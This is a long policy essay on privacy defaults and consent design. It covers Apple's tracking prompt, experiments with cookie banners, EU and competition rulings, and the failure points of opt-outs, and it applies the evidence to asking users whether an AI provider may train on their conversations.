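The bioethicists MacKay and Robinson argue that presumed consent to organ donation influences people without giving them reasons, and so bypasses their capacity to decide. They consider this a wrong that other considerations would have to outweigh, and would instead require people to choose whether to donate. Sunstein answers their paper in *Autonomy by Default*.

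Sunstein replies that defaults are everywhere and mostly harmless. Nobody thinks a printer that prints on one side of the paper violates its owner's autonomy. Defaults can even increase autonomy by leaving people free to think about things that matter more to them. Sunstein considers a default objectionable when it takes something from people without their explicit consent, as when a tax authority gives 1 per cent of everyone's after-tax income to charity unless they object. Most people oppose such a scheme, even though they could easily opt out.

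This reply is a large concession to the critics. It allows defaults that only change how a product works for its user, such as the length of a chatbot's answers, but counts against defaults that transfer something from the user to the company, even if the total gain is positive. Whether it counts against an AI setting therefore depends on what belongs to the user. A provider could say that people who let it train on their chats still have the chats and have lost nothing. A user could answer that they have lost control over who uses their words, and Sunstein's principle does not settle that disagreement.

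Sunstein's defence also assumes that opting out is easy and almost free. A default with an opt-out buried in the settings falls outside it.

Another reply is that companies can tell people what a default is meant to do. Lemken reviewed 61 articles and concluded that disclosed defaults work about as well as undisclosed ones. Companies therefore have little reason to hide their intentions, though disclosure also seems to do little to free people from a default's influence. Lemken thinks requiring people to make an active choice can ease both the autonomy problem and the harm to people whom the default does not suit. That is a good argument for asking about the few settings that take something from the user, but a much weaker one for asking about the rest, where the questions would mostly waste people's time.

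### Apple's compulsory question about tracking

In April 2021 Apple replaced an opt-out with a compulsory question on iPhones and iPads worldwide. Each device has a random number, the Identifier for Advertisers, that lets companies recognise the device in different apps. Advertisers use the number to choose which ads to show someone and to check whether that person then buys the product. Before the change, apps could read the number unless the user found and turned on a switch called "Limit Ad Tracking".

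Under the new system, App Tracking Transparency (ATT), tracking is off by default. To get the number, an app must show a prompt that Apple largely wrote, and the user has to either allow tracking or select "Ask App Not to Track". Users can also refuse all apps at once in the phone's settings.

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, measured the effect using data on about 30 billion ad impressions a day in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of Apple ad traffic that companies could track fell from 73 to 18 per cent. On Android phones, where the default did not change, the trackable share stayed at about 94 per cent.

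Opt-in rates for ATT vary widely, partly because analysts divide by different groups. On the last day of the period that Kraft and colleagues studied, 46 per cent of adults had refused all apps in their settings. Apps had asked 93 per cent of the others, and 64 per cent of those had refused. So 36 per cent of the people asked had said yes, but only 17 per cent of all traffic was trackable. (These are shares of ad traffic, which give more weight to people who use their phones a lot.)

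The analytics company Adjust put the opt-in rate at 16 per cent in May 2021 and 25 per cent about a year later, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. Adjust's *Mobile app trends* (2026) reports 38 per cent for early 2026, but that figure covers only users who permit tracking requests. If 46 per cent of users still block these requests, about a fifth of all users agree to tracking.

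Before apps had to ask permission to track users, only 21 per cent of users had turned tracking off. Most people refused once apps had to ask, so leaving tracking on was not good evidence that a user wanted it.

The wording of the prompt explains part of the refusal. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain either the ATT prompt or the friendlier one that Apple uses for its own advertising. 13 per cent said they would agree to the ATT prompt, compared with 25 per cent for the friendlier one. The ATT prompt also made more people believe, wrongly, that agreeing would give the app their location. Two of the five researchers work for Meta, which lost heavily from the change, and the participants were answering a survey, not setting up a real app. Even with the friendlier prompt, three quarters refused,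 so the wording cannot account for most of the drop in tracking.

#### Fraud and advertising revenue

The change may have protected people from fraud. Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, argue that fraudsters rely on fresh personal data that they can link across sources, and that ATT reduced the supply. Because ATT affected only Apple devices, the researchers could compare US zip codes with many iPhones to those with few, before and after April 2021. Where the iPhone share was ten percentage points higher, complaints to the CFPB fell by a further 6.1 per cent. They also roughly estimate that ATT saved consumers $274 million a year, about 2 per cent of the fraud losses Americans reported in 2024.

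The comparison assumes that, without ATT, complaints would have followed the same trend in both kinds of area. They did so before the change, and afterwards the fall was mainly in complaints involving stolen personal data, with little change in those about mortgages or student loans. But the effect seems large for one advertising identifier. In the average zip code, 46 per cent of phones are iPhones, so the estimate implies about a quarter fewer complaints there than in a zip code with no iPhones. Fraud probably did fall, but the $274 million figure is too uncertain to use in a calculation like the one above.

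App publishers and advertisers bore the costs. Kraft and colleagues found that ads shown to trackable users sold for 51 per cent more in the United States, and estimated that publishers' ad revenue from Apple users fell by 21 per cent. They calculated the fall by applying the price gap from February 2022 to the periods before and after the change, without observing the revenue itself.

Small online shops that found their customers through Facebook and Instagram appear to have suffered most. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) found that click-through rates fell by 37 per cent for the Meta ads that depended most on tracking. Firms moved some of their spending to Google, but those that had relied more on Meta still lost between 8 and 40 per cent of their revenue relative to those that had relied on it less, depending on the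 method. The paper's 2024 draft put the loss at 39 per cent and traced it mainly to a shortage of new customers. Some of those customers presumably bought from other firms, so the shops' losses overstate the cost to the economy.

#### The competition cases

Apple also sells advertising, so it was setting a default for its competitors. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) cites reports that App Tracking Transparency greatly increased Apple's share of advertising on iPhones, partly because Apple's own practices may not count as tracking under its definition.

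France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over App Tracking Transparency (ATT), the prompt that asks users whether an app may track them. In its press release *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepts the aim of ATT but objects to its design. The prompt did not meet the legal requirements for consent, so app publishers had to show a second one. Users had to agree twice to allow tracking but only had to refuse once to block it, while Apple asked only once for its own advertising. The French data protection authority advised that minor changes would allow the ATT prompt to also obtain valid consent for publishers without weakening users' protection.

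The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025 for the same double request. Apple said it would appeal (Ferrari and Hirst, 2025, *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules*).

Germany's Bundeskartellamt instead negotiated a new design. Its preliminary view was that Apple's prompts steered people towards refusing other companies' tracking and accepting Apple's own advertising. The case closed in August 2026 without a fine or a finding of infringement, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Apple agreed to remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the prompt in Germany, and to make it more like the prompt for Apple's own advertising. Publishers may merge the two consent requests into one and use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. The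 commitments last seven years. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said the aim was to let users make a free and informed decision, not to increase consent.

ZAW (2026), the German advertising industry's association, welcomed the outcome and said it gave companies a basis for claiming damages. *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (Reuter, 2026), a commentary on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, called the outcome a requirement to manipulate users. *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen* (Dachwitz, 2026), on the same site, predicted longer and more complicated requests. Merging the two prompts should make answering less work, but the longer explanation will make it more work, since 4,000 characters is about 600 words and few people will read that much before opening an app.

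## Designing the request for consent: what cookie banners show

Apple asks users about tracking in one way on its own devices, whereas websites use thousands of different consent banners, the notices that invite visitors to accept or refuse tracking. Most banners concern cookies, small pieces of text that a website stores in a browser and can use to recognise that browser later. EU law requires consent for cookies that a site does not strictly need, and the GDPR raised the standard for that consent in May 2018. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) report in *(Un)informed Consent* that the share of popular European websites with a banner rose from 46 per cent in January 2018 to 62 per cent soon after the GDPR took effect.

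Cookie banners have produced more evidence than any other kind of request for personal data, because the companies that supply ready-made banners log millions of answers and a researcher who changes a button can see the effect within days. None of the experiments below tested an AI product, but a provider that wants permission to train on people's conversations has to make the same design decisions: which buttons to show, whether to tick anything in advance, and what to do when someone closes the window without answering.

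### Boxes ticked in advance

Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz and colleagues ran three experiments on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Each visitor saw one version of the cookie banner, and the site applied their choice.

The first experiment moved a plain accept-or-decline notice around the screen. When the notice was in the lower left corner, 37 per cent of visitors responded to it. When it was a bar across the top, where it covered little except the site's header, only 3 per cent did. People seem to answer a banner mainly because it is in their way. Of 61 visitors who clicked and later filled in a survey, 44 said they had clicked because the notice annoyed them.

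The second experiment, with about 36,000 visitors, produced the largest effect. Some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with a checkbox for each and a button to submit. Among those who either accepted or refused everything, 0.16 per cent accepted when the boxes started empty and 84 per cent when they started ticked.

Neither percentage shows how many visitors wanted cookies. Someone in a hurry could press the button without reading the options, and the site would record consent if the boxes started ticked and refusal if they started empty. By the arcsine formula that Jachimowicz and colleagues used, the effect size is about 2.2, more than three times their average of 0.68 for defaults. Both percentages leave out visitors who ignored the banner, but the gap remains large when they are included. On phones, about 30 per cent of all visitors accepted everything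 when the boxes started ticked, compared with under 0.1 per cent when they started empty.

Records from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other companies, show the same pattern on 2,000 websites. Six per cent of visitors accepted all cookies when the boxes started empty, compared with 99 per cent when they were already ticked. The sites chose their own designs, so this was not an experiment, but the records make it unlikely that the German result was specific to one shop.

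Wording mattered much less. In the third experiment, 32,225 visitors read either that the site "uses cookies" or that it "collects your data", with or without a link to the privacy policy. The wording changed responses only slightly, and the link had no significant effect on whether people responded.

### Refusal behind an extra click

Pre-ticked boxes were still common after the GDPR had ruled them out. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) used an automated search of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK to collect consent banners from 680 that used one of five leading banner suppliers. On 56 per cent of these sites, boxes for optional purposes or companies were pre-ticked. Half had no button for refusing everything, and only 13 per cent made refusing as easy as accepting. Only 12 per cent met all three of the study's minimum conditions: a clear act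 of consent, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes.

The researchers then tested what happens when the first page has no "reject all" button. Forty people in the United States, mostly young and university-educated, installed a browser extension that added pop-ups to the websites they visited. Moving the button to a later page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes or the companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the pop-up blocked the page made no difference to the answers, although people ignored the non-blocking version far more often.

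The sample was small, at 40 people, but each answered 32 pop-ups. For the version that blocked the page, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the missing button was 15 to 29 points, so the direction of the effect is clear but its exact size is uncertain.

The same change had a large effect on real websites. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues analysed over 4 million answers to cookie banners on 434 websites that used the same banner supplier in *I Refuse if You Let Me* (2023). The standard banner offered "Accept All" and "Custom Permissions", so refusing took several clicks. In late August 2022 the supplier added a "Reject All" button for visitors from countries under the GDPR. The share of those visitors who refused at least some cookies rose from 3.5 to 20.6 per cent. In other regions, where the banner stayed the same, the rate did not change significantly.

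The study compared two periods and was not a randomised experiment. The supplier gained many client websites during the study, so some of the European answers in the second period came from sites that were not in the first. Europeans also gave only about 72,000 of the 4 million answers, because most of the supplier's business is in Latin America. But refusals rose sharply when the button appeared, and only where it appeared, so the button is by far the most likely cause.

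### Separating obstruction, order and colour

A banner that hides the refusal button usually also puts "accept" first and gives it a bright colour. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) set out to measure the effect of each tactic separately. They paid 563 Chrome users in the United States to install an extension that showed one of six banner designs, chosen at random for each website. Participants visited 20 assigned sites, then browsed as usual for a week. Where a site had its own consent form, the extension passed on the participant's answer, so many of the choices had real effects.

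With all the options visible and no steering, 61 per cent accepted everything during ordinary browsing, 14 per cent refused everything, and 22 per cent closed the banner without answering. On the assigned sites, 65 per cent accepted, 24 per cent refused and 8 per cent closed it.

Hiding the refusal button behind "Cookie Settings" cut refusals from 24 to about 6 per cent on the assigned sites, and from 14 to about 5 per cent in ordinary browsing. On the assigned sites, refusals fell by 18 points but acceptance rose by only 8. The other users who would have refused closed the banner or went into the settings and accepted some categories.

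Hiding the "accept" button had an even larger effect, lowering acceptance by 43 points in ordinary browsing. Most of that drop came from people who closed the banner instead. People therefore choose either answer less often when it takes an extra click. If a regulator made companies hide "accept", fewer people would accept, but that would not show that the public opposed tracking.

Order and colour had much less effect. Putting "accept" at the top raised acceptance by 4 points in ordinary browsing and had no detectable effect on the assigned sites. Greying out the other buttons as well had no measurable further effect. Utz and colleagues found a larger effect on phones, where 51 per cent of visitors pressed a highlighted "Accept" button and 39 per cent an unhighlighted one. But the unhighlighted version was a plain text link, which visitors may not have recognised as a button. A designer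 should still give both answers the same appearance, since this has no drawback, but an auditor with limited time should first check whether both answers are on the first page.

### Why the refusal rates differ so much

The share of people who refused tracking varied widely across these studies, from 14 per cent and 21 per cent to nearly everyone. For Apple's prompt, 64 per cent of the people asked refused. Much of the variation comes from how researchers count people who do not answer.

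Jha and colleagues counted only people who submitted an answer, because the supplier kept no record of anyone else. Farronato and colleagues also recorded people who closed the banner. On most American websites, closing the banner means accepting cookies, but when participants were asked afterwards, 52 per cent thought it meant refusing them and 22 per cent thought it meant accepting them. The table shows the results of four ways of counting the same data, which come from ordinary browsing with the neutral banner.

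| What counts as refusing | Share |
|---|---|
| Clicking "reject all", as a share of everyone who responded to or closed the banner | 14% |
| Refusing some or all cookies, as a share of those who answered | 22% |
| Clicking "reject all", or closing the banner and probably meaning to refuse | 30% |
| Clicking "reject all", or closing the banner for any reason | 36% |

The figure in the second row was calculated with the same method Jha and colleagues used, and it is almost the same as their 21 per cent. The match may be partly luck, since one study paid Americans to take part and the other recorded ordinary European visitors. The results differ when refusing takes extra clicks. About 13 per cent of the paid participants still refused at least some cookies, compared with 3.5 per cent of the European visitors, counted in the same way. People who know they are in a study may take more trouble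 over their answers. The experimental settings page also made refusing easy, with every box empty.

The effect of hiding the refuse button also depends on the sample. Nouwens and colleagues recruited largely through a computer science mailing list, and their participants refused 34 per cent of the time across all the designs. More of them wanted to refuse than in the larger experiment, so hiding the button could change more answers. This difference helps explain why acceptance rose by 22 to 23 points in their experiment and by only 5 to 8 in the larger one, where participants could also close the banner with a cross.

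Most visitors to the German shop arrived from a search engine and 85 per cent left within ten seconds, so they had little reason to help the site by accepting cookies. On the lists with empty boxes, visitors also needed several clicks to agree to everything but only one to refuse. The near-universal refusal there was as much a result of the design as the near-universal acceptance on Cookiebot's pre-ticked banners.

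Whether an answer has real consequences could also matter, but the evidence is limited. After allowing for what people thought closing the banner did, Farronato and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of participants wanted to refuse, both on the assigned sites and in their own browsing. However, how often they answered differed between the two settings. An artificial task may therefore measure preferences fairly well but overstate how attentive people will be to the question.

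Anyone quoting a consent rate should give the design of the request, the number of people who saw it, and the number who did not answer. A provider that reports "80 per cent of users who responded agreed" leaves out the people who did not respond, who may be the largest group.

### Applying the results to an AI consent screen

The findings about design probably apply to AI products too, because they depend on people's habits with any screen they must get past to do what they want. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, 93 per cent of interactions never went beyond the first page. An AI provider that puts "Don't allow" behind a "Manage options" link should expect few people to find it.

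A simple request might read "May we use your conversations to train our models?", with two equally prominent buttons, "Allow" and "Don't allow", and nothing selected in advance. If the window has a close button, the screen should say what it does, and closing the window should leave training off. If closing counted as agreement, the provider would enroll many people who believed they had said no.

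The screen should also say that the assistant will work either way, if this is true. When Utz and colleagues asked 94 people what would happen if they declined cookies, 28 expected to lose access to the website. Some people may agree to a request only because they think they have to.

Important facts need to be in the consent request itself, not behind a link. Where Jha and colleagues could record clicks on both the cookie policy and the privacy policy, only 0.24 per cent of answers came from someone who had opened either. If employees may read users' conversations with an AI product, almost nobody will learn this from the privacy policy.

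Providers often want permission for several uses, such as training and advertising. The GDPR requires consent to be specific to a purpose, but few people use detailed controls. People accepted some optional categories and refused others in only 647 of 4 million answers. Among those who did, 58 per cent allowed statistics and 22 per cent allowed marketing. This suggests asking a short, separate question about each of the one or two uses that matter most. A long list of switches could meet the legal requirement, but most people would submit it unchanged.

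The fact that 61 per cent of people accept cookies does not show that most would let a company train on their chats. A chatbot conversation can contain medical or family matters that a cookie would not reveal, and Farronato and colleagues found that people accepted cookies less often on adult, political and government websites. But people also accepted them more often on sites they used regularly, and many people use the same chatbot every day. The banner studies cannot show which of these opposing influences is stronger.

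Design may also affect choices by a different amount in AI products. A cookie banner interrupts someone who may leave the site in seconds, and another will appear on the next site, whereas an AI provider may ask about training only once. In donation experiments, White and colleagues found a much smaller default effect when people had time to think, so design could matter less if an AI product asks at a well-chosen time. At sign-up, however, people are eager to start using the product and may behave much as they do with banners. A randomised test of different screens would show which of these is more accurate.

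### Rulings and fines

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Planet49* that a pre-ticked box does not meet this standard. As Nouwens and colleagues note, the court held that such boxes had been invalid under the previous law too. Britain's ICO went further in its guidance, stating that a banner does not comply if it emphasises "agree" over "reject" or puts the refusal option in a "more information" section.

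The best-known penalties for making refusal difficult came from the French data protection authority, the CNIL. In January 2022 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their users could not refuse cookies as easily as they could accept them. Jha and colleagues attribute the spread of "Reject All" buttons, including the one whose effect they measured, to these fines. If they are right, the fines also changed the banners on hundreds of websites that the CNIL had never investigated.

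Nouwens and colleagues recommended pressing banner suppliers directly to sell only lawful designs. This is efficient because one supplier's template can determine what visitors see on hundreds of sites. They also suggested that regulators use automated searches like theirs. Software can detect ticked boxes and missing refusal buttons on thousands of sites, although it is much worse at judging whether an explanation is clear.

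Regulators disagree about what it means when a user closes a banner without making a choice. Farronato and colleagues cite a legal study which found that the French and Luxembourg authorities treat it as a refusal, while those of Italy and Sweden treat it as indecision. Neither counts as consent, but the two interpretations could lead to different rules on how soon a website may ask again.

### The EU's proposed cookie rules

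The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that is still under negotiation, would limit repeated requests for consent. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Under that position, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, websites would have to let visitors refuse with one click and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months after a refusal. The European Commission had proposed six months.

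Someone who refuses cookies on 50 websites and keeps returning to all of them could face up to 150 repeat requests a year under the Council's text and 100 under the Commission's. Either limit would still be better than letting a site ask at every visit, and would restrict the repeated requests that can make a protective default "slippery", in Willis's term.

The Council would also allow cookies without consent for six purposes, including security, a site's own anonymous visitor statistics, and measuring advertisements that depend only on the content of the page. A site that only counts its visitors would no longer need a banner, but consent would still be required for tracking people across websites, where most of the disputed tracking takes place.

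These provisions cover storing or reading information on a person's device, so they presumably would not apply to a chatbot company's request to train on conversations held on its own servers. An AI provider could still follow both rules voluntarily by offering one-click refusal and waiting several months before asking again.

#### The browser signal that the Council removed

The Commission had also proposed a way to avoid most banners. Its Article 88b would have let people state a preference once in their browser, which would send it automatically to every website. Websites would have had to follow that preference, and large browser makers would have had to offer this feature after four years. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council deleted this article, along with Article 88a, which would have moved the cookie rules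 into the GDPR.

The deletion drew criticism months before the Council had settled its position. Dachwitz wrote in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (June 2026) that the signal was the only proposal in the package not mainly for the benefit of companies, and that the Council wanted to remove it after intensive lobbying. Removing it is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's stated aim of limiting "consent fatigue".

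The main argument for a signal is that it saves time. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each neutral banner during ordinary browsing. They combined these times with people's choices in an economic model to estimate, in dollars per week, how much users gain or lose under each arrangement. Only the differences between these dollar figures are meaningful. The model sorts users into three groups: "acceptors" (45 per cent), "rejectors" (18 per cent) and "discerners" (37 per cent), who have milder preferences and are more willing to adjust the settings.

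| Arrangement | All users | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal hidden, closing means accepting | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| All options visible, closing means refusing | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| All options visible, closing means accepting | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| Browser refuses everything for everyone | 4.98 | 4.76 | 5.03 | 5.24 |
| Each user chooses once in the browser | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

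According to the model, even people who like cookies would be better off with a browser that refused them all than with any of the banners, because they would never have to answer another banner. The researchers calculate that the best banner would match a browser setting only if people could answer it in 0.64 seconds.

Among the banners, treating closing as acceptance does better on average than treating it as refusal, but only by seven cents a week, while rejectors lose about a dollar. That gain is a weak reason to count closing a banner as consent, especially when so many people who close one think they are refusing.

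The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking. They depend on the assumption that people see a banner on every site they visit each week, although most sites remember an answer for some time. They also depend on the assumption that people's choices reflect what is good for them. In addition, the paper's description of the model swaps the share of people who thought closing the banner meant accepting with the share who thought it meant refusing. This is probably a slip in the text, because the estimate that 30 per cent wanted to refuse makes sense only if most people who closed the banner meant to refuse. If the error is in the calculations, the figures for the three banners would change, but the time saved by a browser setting would not.

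One consent setting per person would capture most of the variation in people's choices, because differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between sites. A single setting cannot reflect how much a person trusts each website, however, and 31 per cent of participants gave different answers on different sites when shown a neutral banner. A browser-level signal could therefore allow exceptions for sites that a person trusts. When asked, 62 per cent of participants preferred a browser-level tool and 13 per cent preferred to choose site by site.

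Publishers have a more serious objection, which is that the model includes only users' gains and losses. If most people refused once and never saw another request, websites would lose revenue from targeted advertising, as app publishers did after Apple's change. Some might charge for subscriptions, show more advertisements or publish less, which would have drawbacks for users too. Someone deciding whether to restore Article 88b would need an estimate of those losses, which the banner experiments do not provide.

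A signal would also give browser makers a great deal of power. They could send "refuse" by default, which would stop the tracking of millions of people who had never been asked, or hide the setting, which would leave most of them tracked. Google makes the most widely used browser and earns much of its money from advertising, so it would have an interest in the outcome, as Apple did with its tracking prompt. The law could address this by requiring browsers to ask each user once, with two equal buttons and nothing preselected.

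Finally, websites may ignore the signal. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because companies did not have to respect it. Article 88b would have made compliance compulsory, as some US states already do for Global Privacy Control. The Council removed the article, which the evidence from users suggests was the most valuable part of the cookie reform, and kept the improvements to the banner. One-click refusal will help people who want to refuse cookies, but they will still have to do so on every site, and up to three times a year on sites they keep visiting.

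## Making an opt-out that people use and companies honour

People who object must start an opt-out themselves, whereas a consent banner asks them to choose. An opt-out can fail at any of five steps. The person must know that it exists, find it and complete it. The company must then apply the request, and the request must cover the data that matters to that person.

### How moderate losses add up

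Suppose a company trains its chatbot on conversations by default and 1,000 users object. Half of them know they can opt out. Of those, 40 per cent find the control, and 80 per cent of those finish the process. The company correctly applies 90 per cent of the requests it receives. None of these invented rates looks disastrous on its own, but together they leave only 144 of the 1,000 users protected, or about 14 per cent.

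| Step | Share who get through | People left | People protected if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of the opt-out | 50% | 500 | 288 |
| Finds it | 40% | 200 | 360 |
| Completes it | 80% | 160 | 180 |
| Company applies it | 90% | 144 | 160 |

The last column shows that the company would protect 16 more people by fixing its systems so that every request took effect, and another 216 by putting the control where everyone who looks for it finds it.

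A low opt-out rate is weak evidence that people accept a setting. The company in this example receives 160 requests. If it has 3,000 users, about 5 per cent of them have asked to opt out, even though a third object to the default. The company could wrongly claim that the other 95 per cent are happy with it.

How much protection the 144 people get depends on what the opt-out covers. For example, someone who finds ChatGPT's switch after two years cannot use it to withdraw their chats from those years.

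Few studies measure the first step directly, because people who have never heard of a setting don't appear in a company's logs. Apple's tracking switch gives a rough figure for the first three steps together. Only 21 per cent of users had turned tracking off in the phone's settings, but more than three quarters blocked or refused it once apps had to ask. If everyone who blocked or refused tracking had objected from the start, only about one in four of them had managed to opt out in the settings, compared with 16 per cent in the example. The true share was probably higher, because the wording of Apple's prompt led some people to refuse who would not otherwise have objected.

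Opt-outs are often hard to find on ordinary websites. *PrivAudit* (2026), a study of how websites comply with California's privacy law, cites research in which only about 2 per cent of 500,000 sites displayed the "Do Not Sell" link that the law prescribes. Visitors therefore rarely see the link, though the figure is not a compliance rate, because many of those sites were probably too small for the law to apply. In another study that *PrivAudit* cites, researchers went through the whole opt-out process on 330 websites, and nearly 30 per cent of their requests failed.

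Companies can carry out requests reliably when they hold the data themselves. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) reports that the company completed 98 per cent of the roughly 752,000 deletion requests it received in 2024. The figures are OpenAI's own and cover requests to delete data, not requests to stop training on it. Far more requests fail when they have to pass through several companies, as in web advertising.

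Three designs are meant to reduce these losses: a toggle in each product, a central register that companies must check, and a signal that the person's own software sends.

### A toggle in each product

Most AI products use a toggle for opting out. The company that offers the toggle also holds the data, so it doesn't have to pass the request to another company. But people must repeat the process for every product and trust each company to preserve their choice.

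A toggle becomes confusing when the company offers a second control for the same thing. OpenAI has a switch in ChatGPT's settings and a "do not train on my content" request in its privacy portal. In September 2026 a developer argued in a widely shared thread that having two controls made it look as if OpenAI might train on the chats of people who had used only the switch. An OpenAI representative called the claim "flatly false" and said that either control was enough, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI. That is correct for ChatGPT conversations. But according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as updated in March 2026, a portal request also covered Sora, the company's video generator, and the ChatGPT switch did not.

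A more serious failure is a toggle that changes without the user's knowledge. On 9 and 10 September 2026, users of the forum Hacker News reported that ChatGPT's training toggle had turned itself back on. According to The AI Downside, one user had noted when they turned it off, another had turned it off only the week before, and a third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, notably in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but did not explain the reports.

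These reports do not show that OpenAI reset anyone's choice on purpose, or how common the problem is. People misremember what they did, and someone with two accounts may have checked the wrong one. Users whose switch had stayed off also had less reason to post. But an accidental reset is plausible, because a stored setting can get lost when an account moves between plans.

OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* states that the setting applies to the account, not to a device, so updating the app on one phone should not change it. If the reports are accurate, either OpenAI's servers changed the stored value or the app displayed the wrong one. Only a change on the server would allow new chats to be used for training, and the user cannot tell from the screen which happened.

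A provider could prevent most such disputes cheaply. The settings page could show when the value last changed, on which device and why. The provider could email the user whenever training goes from off to on. It could also treat a missing or unreadable value as a refusal, so that a software fault would reduce the company's training data rather than expose the user's conversations.

### A central register

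In the 1990s, Americans who disliked sales calls had to ask each company separately to stop, much as people must now opt out separately with each AI company. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission replaced that arrangement with a single list, the National Do Not Call Registry. A person adds a phone number once, for free, and telemarketers must check their call lists against the registry at least every 31 days. Registrations originally expired after five years, but Congress made them permanent in 2008, so nobody has to renew. The registry holds about 250 million numbers.

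A register lets people opt out in a single visit, however many companies there are. It does less to make companies comply. Established firms mostly have good reason to, since a single illegal call can cost them tens of thousands of dollars. Fraudsters ignore the register, and cheap internet calling with faked numbers has made them hard to trace, so people who have signed up still receive unwanted calls. Charities, political campaigns, pollsters and companies from which the person has recently bought something are also still allowed to call.

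A register for AI training would also need something to identify each person, such as an email address, and many people have several. The bigger problem is that violations would be hard to detect. People know when a telemarketer calls them and can complain, but they wouldn't notice if a company trained on their chats against their wishes. A regulator would therefore have to inspect companies instead of waiting for complaints.

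### A signal from the browser

The idea of a preference signal is almost thirty years old, and the first two attempts failed.

Under the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), websites were supposed to publish their data practices in a format that browsers could compare with the user's wishes. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute its failure to its complexity and the small number of sites that published such policies. Do Not Track was much simpler, a single message that the user did not want tracking. But Californian law only required websites to say whether they complied with it, so they could lawfully ignore it if they said so. Advertisers gained another excuse to ignore the signal in 2012, when Microsoft decided to turn it on by default in Internet Explorer and they argued that it no longer expressed the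 user's choice.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is about as simple as Do Not Track but has legal force. When it is on, the browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request it sends and sets a value that scripts on the page can read. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a business that receives the signal must stop selling that visitor's personal data or sharing it for targeted advertising. The law covers companies that have revenue of at least $25 million a year, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earn at least half their revenue from selling such data. These companies may still pass data to service providers, whose contracts forbid them to use it for their own purposes.

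The website also has to tell the advertising companies whose code it loads that the visitor has opted out, and it can fail to do this even if it received the opt-out signal correctly. It usually tells them through a short string of characters that their scripts can read. In one older format, "1YYN" means that the site uses version 1 of the format, has notified the visitor of the right to opt out, has recorded an opt-out, and does not belong to a now defunct industry agreement.

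#### What happens after the signal arrives

Researchers can measure compliance by sending the signal and checking whether the string changes. In August 2022, 12 per cent of sites recorded the opt-out. Hausladen and colleagues found 44 per cent in December 2023 and 45 per cent in April 2024. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) reports about 47 per cent for August 2025. The studies used different sites and slightly different tests, so the small rise since December 2023 means little. Despite the large early improvement, about half of the sites that could record an opt-out still fail to do so.

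Those figures leave out sites with no string. Hausladen and colleagues looked for four kinds of record and found at least one for only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data.

Aziz and Wilson also tested whether opt-outs reached advertisers. They sent an automated browser to 7,896 popular websites from Californian internet addresses four times: once without opting out, once with GPC, once using the site's own consent tool, and once with an opt-out string they inserted themselves. In the first crawl, 82.7 per cent of advertisers never received a string, so they could not have learned of an opt-out that way. When the researchers turned on GPC, the advertising company Criteo received an opt-out string in only about 6 per cent of the requests sent to it.

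Opting out reduced tracking a little. Depending on the opt-out method, 57 to 64 per cent of sites loaded fewer tracking pixels, the invisible images that report a visit to another company, but only 5 to 7 per cent stopped loading them altogether. Even the reduction is uncertain, because advertisements vary from one visit to the next and the researchers did not repeat the crawl without an opt-out to see how much the numbers change by chance. Using the site's own consent tool worked better than GPC, which is meant to spare people that effort.

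A commercial audit published in 2026 reached harsher conclusions. The company webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from California and reported that Google continued to track users in 86 per cent of cases despite GPC, according to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at industrial scale, survey finds* (2026). 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55 per cent of the sites set advertising cookies after an opt-out, and that Google, Meta and Microsoft all disputed the audit.

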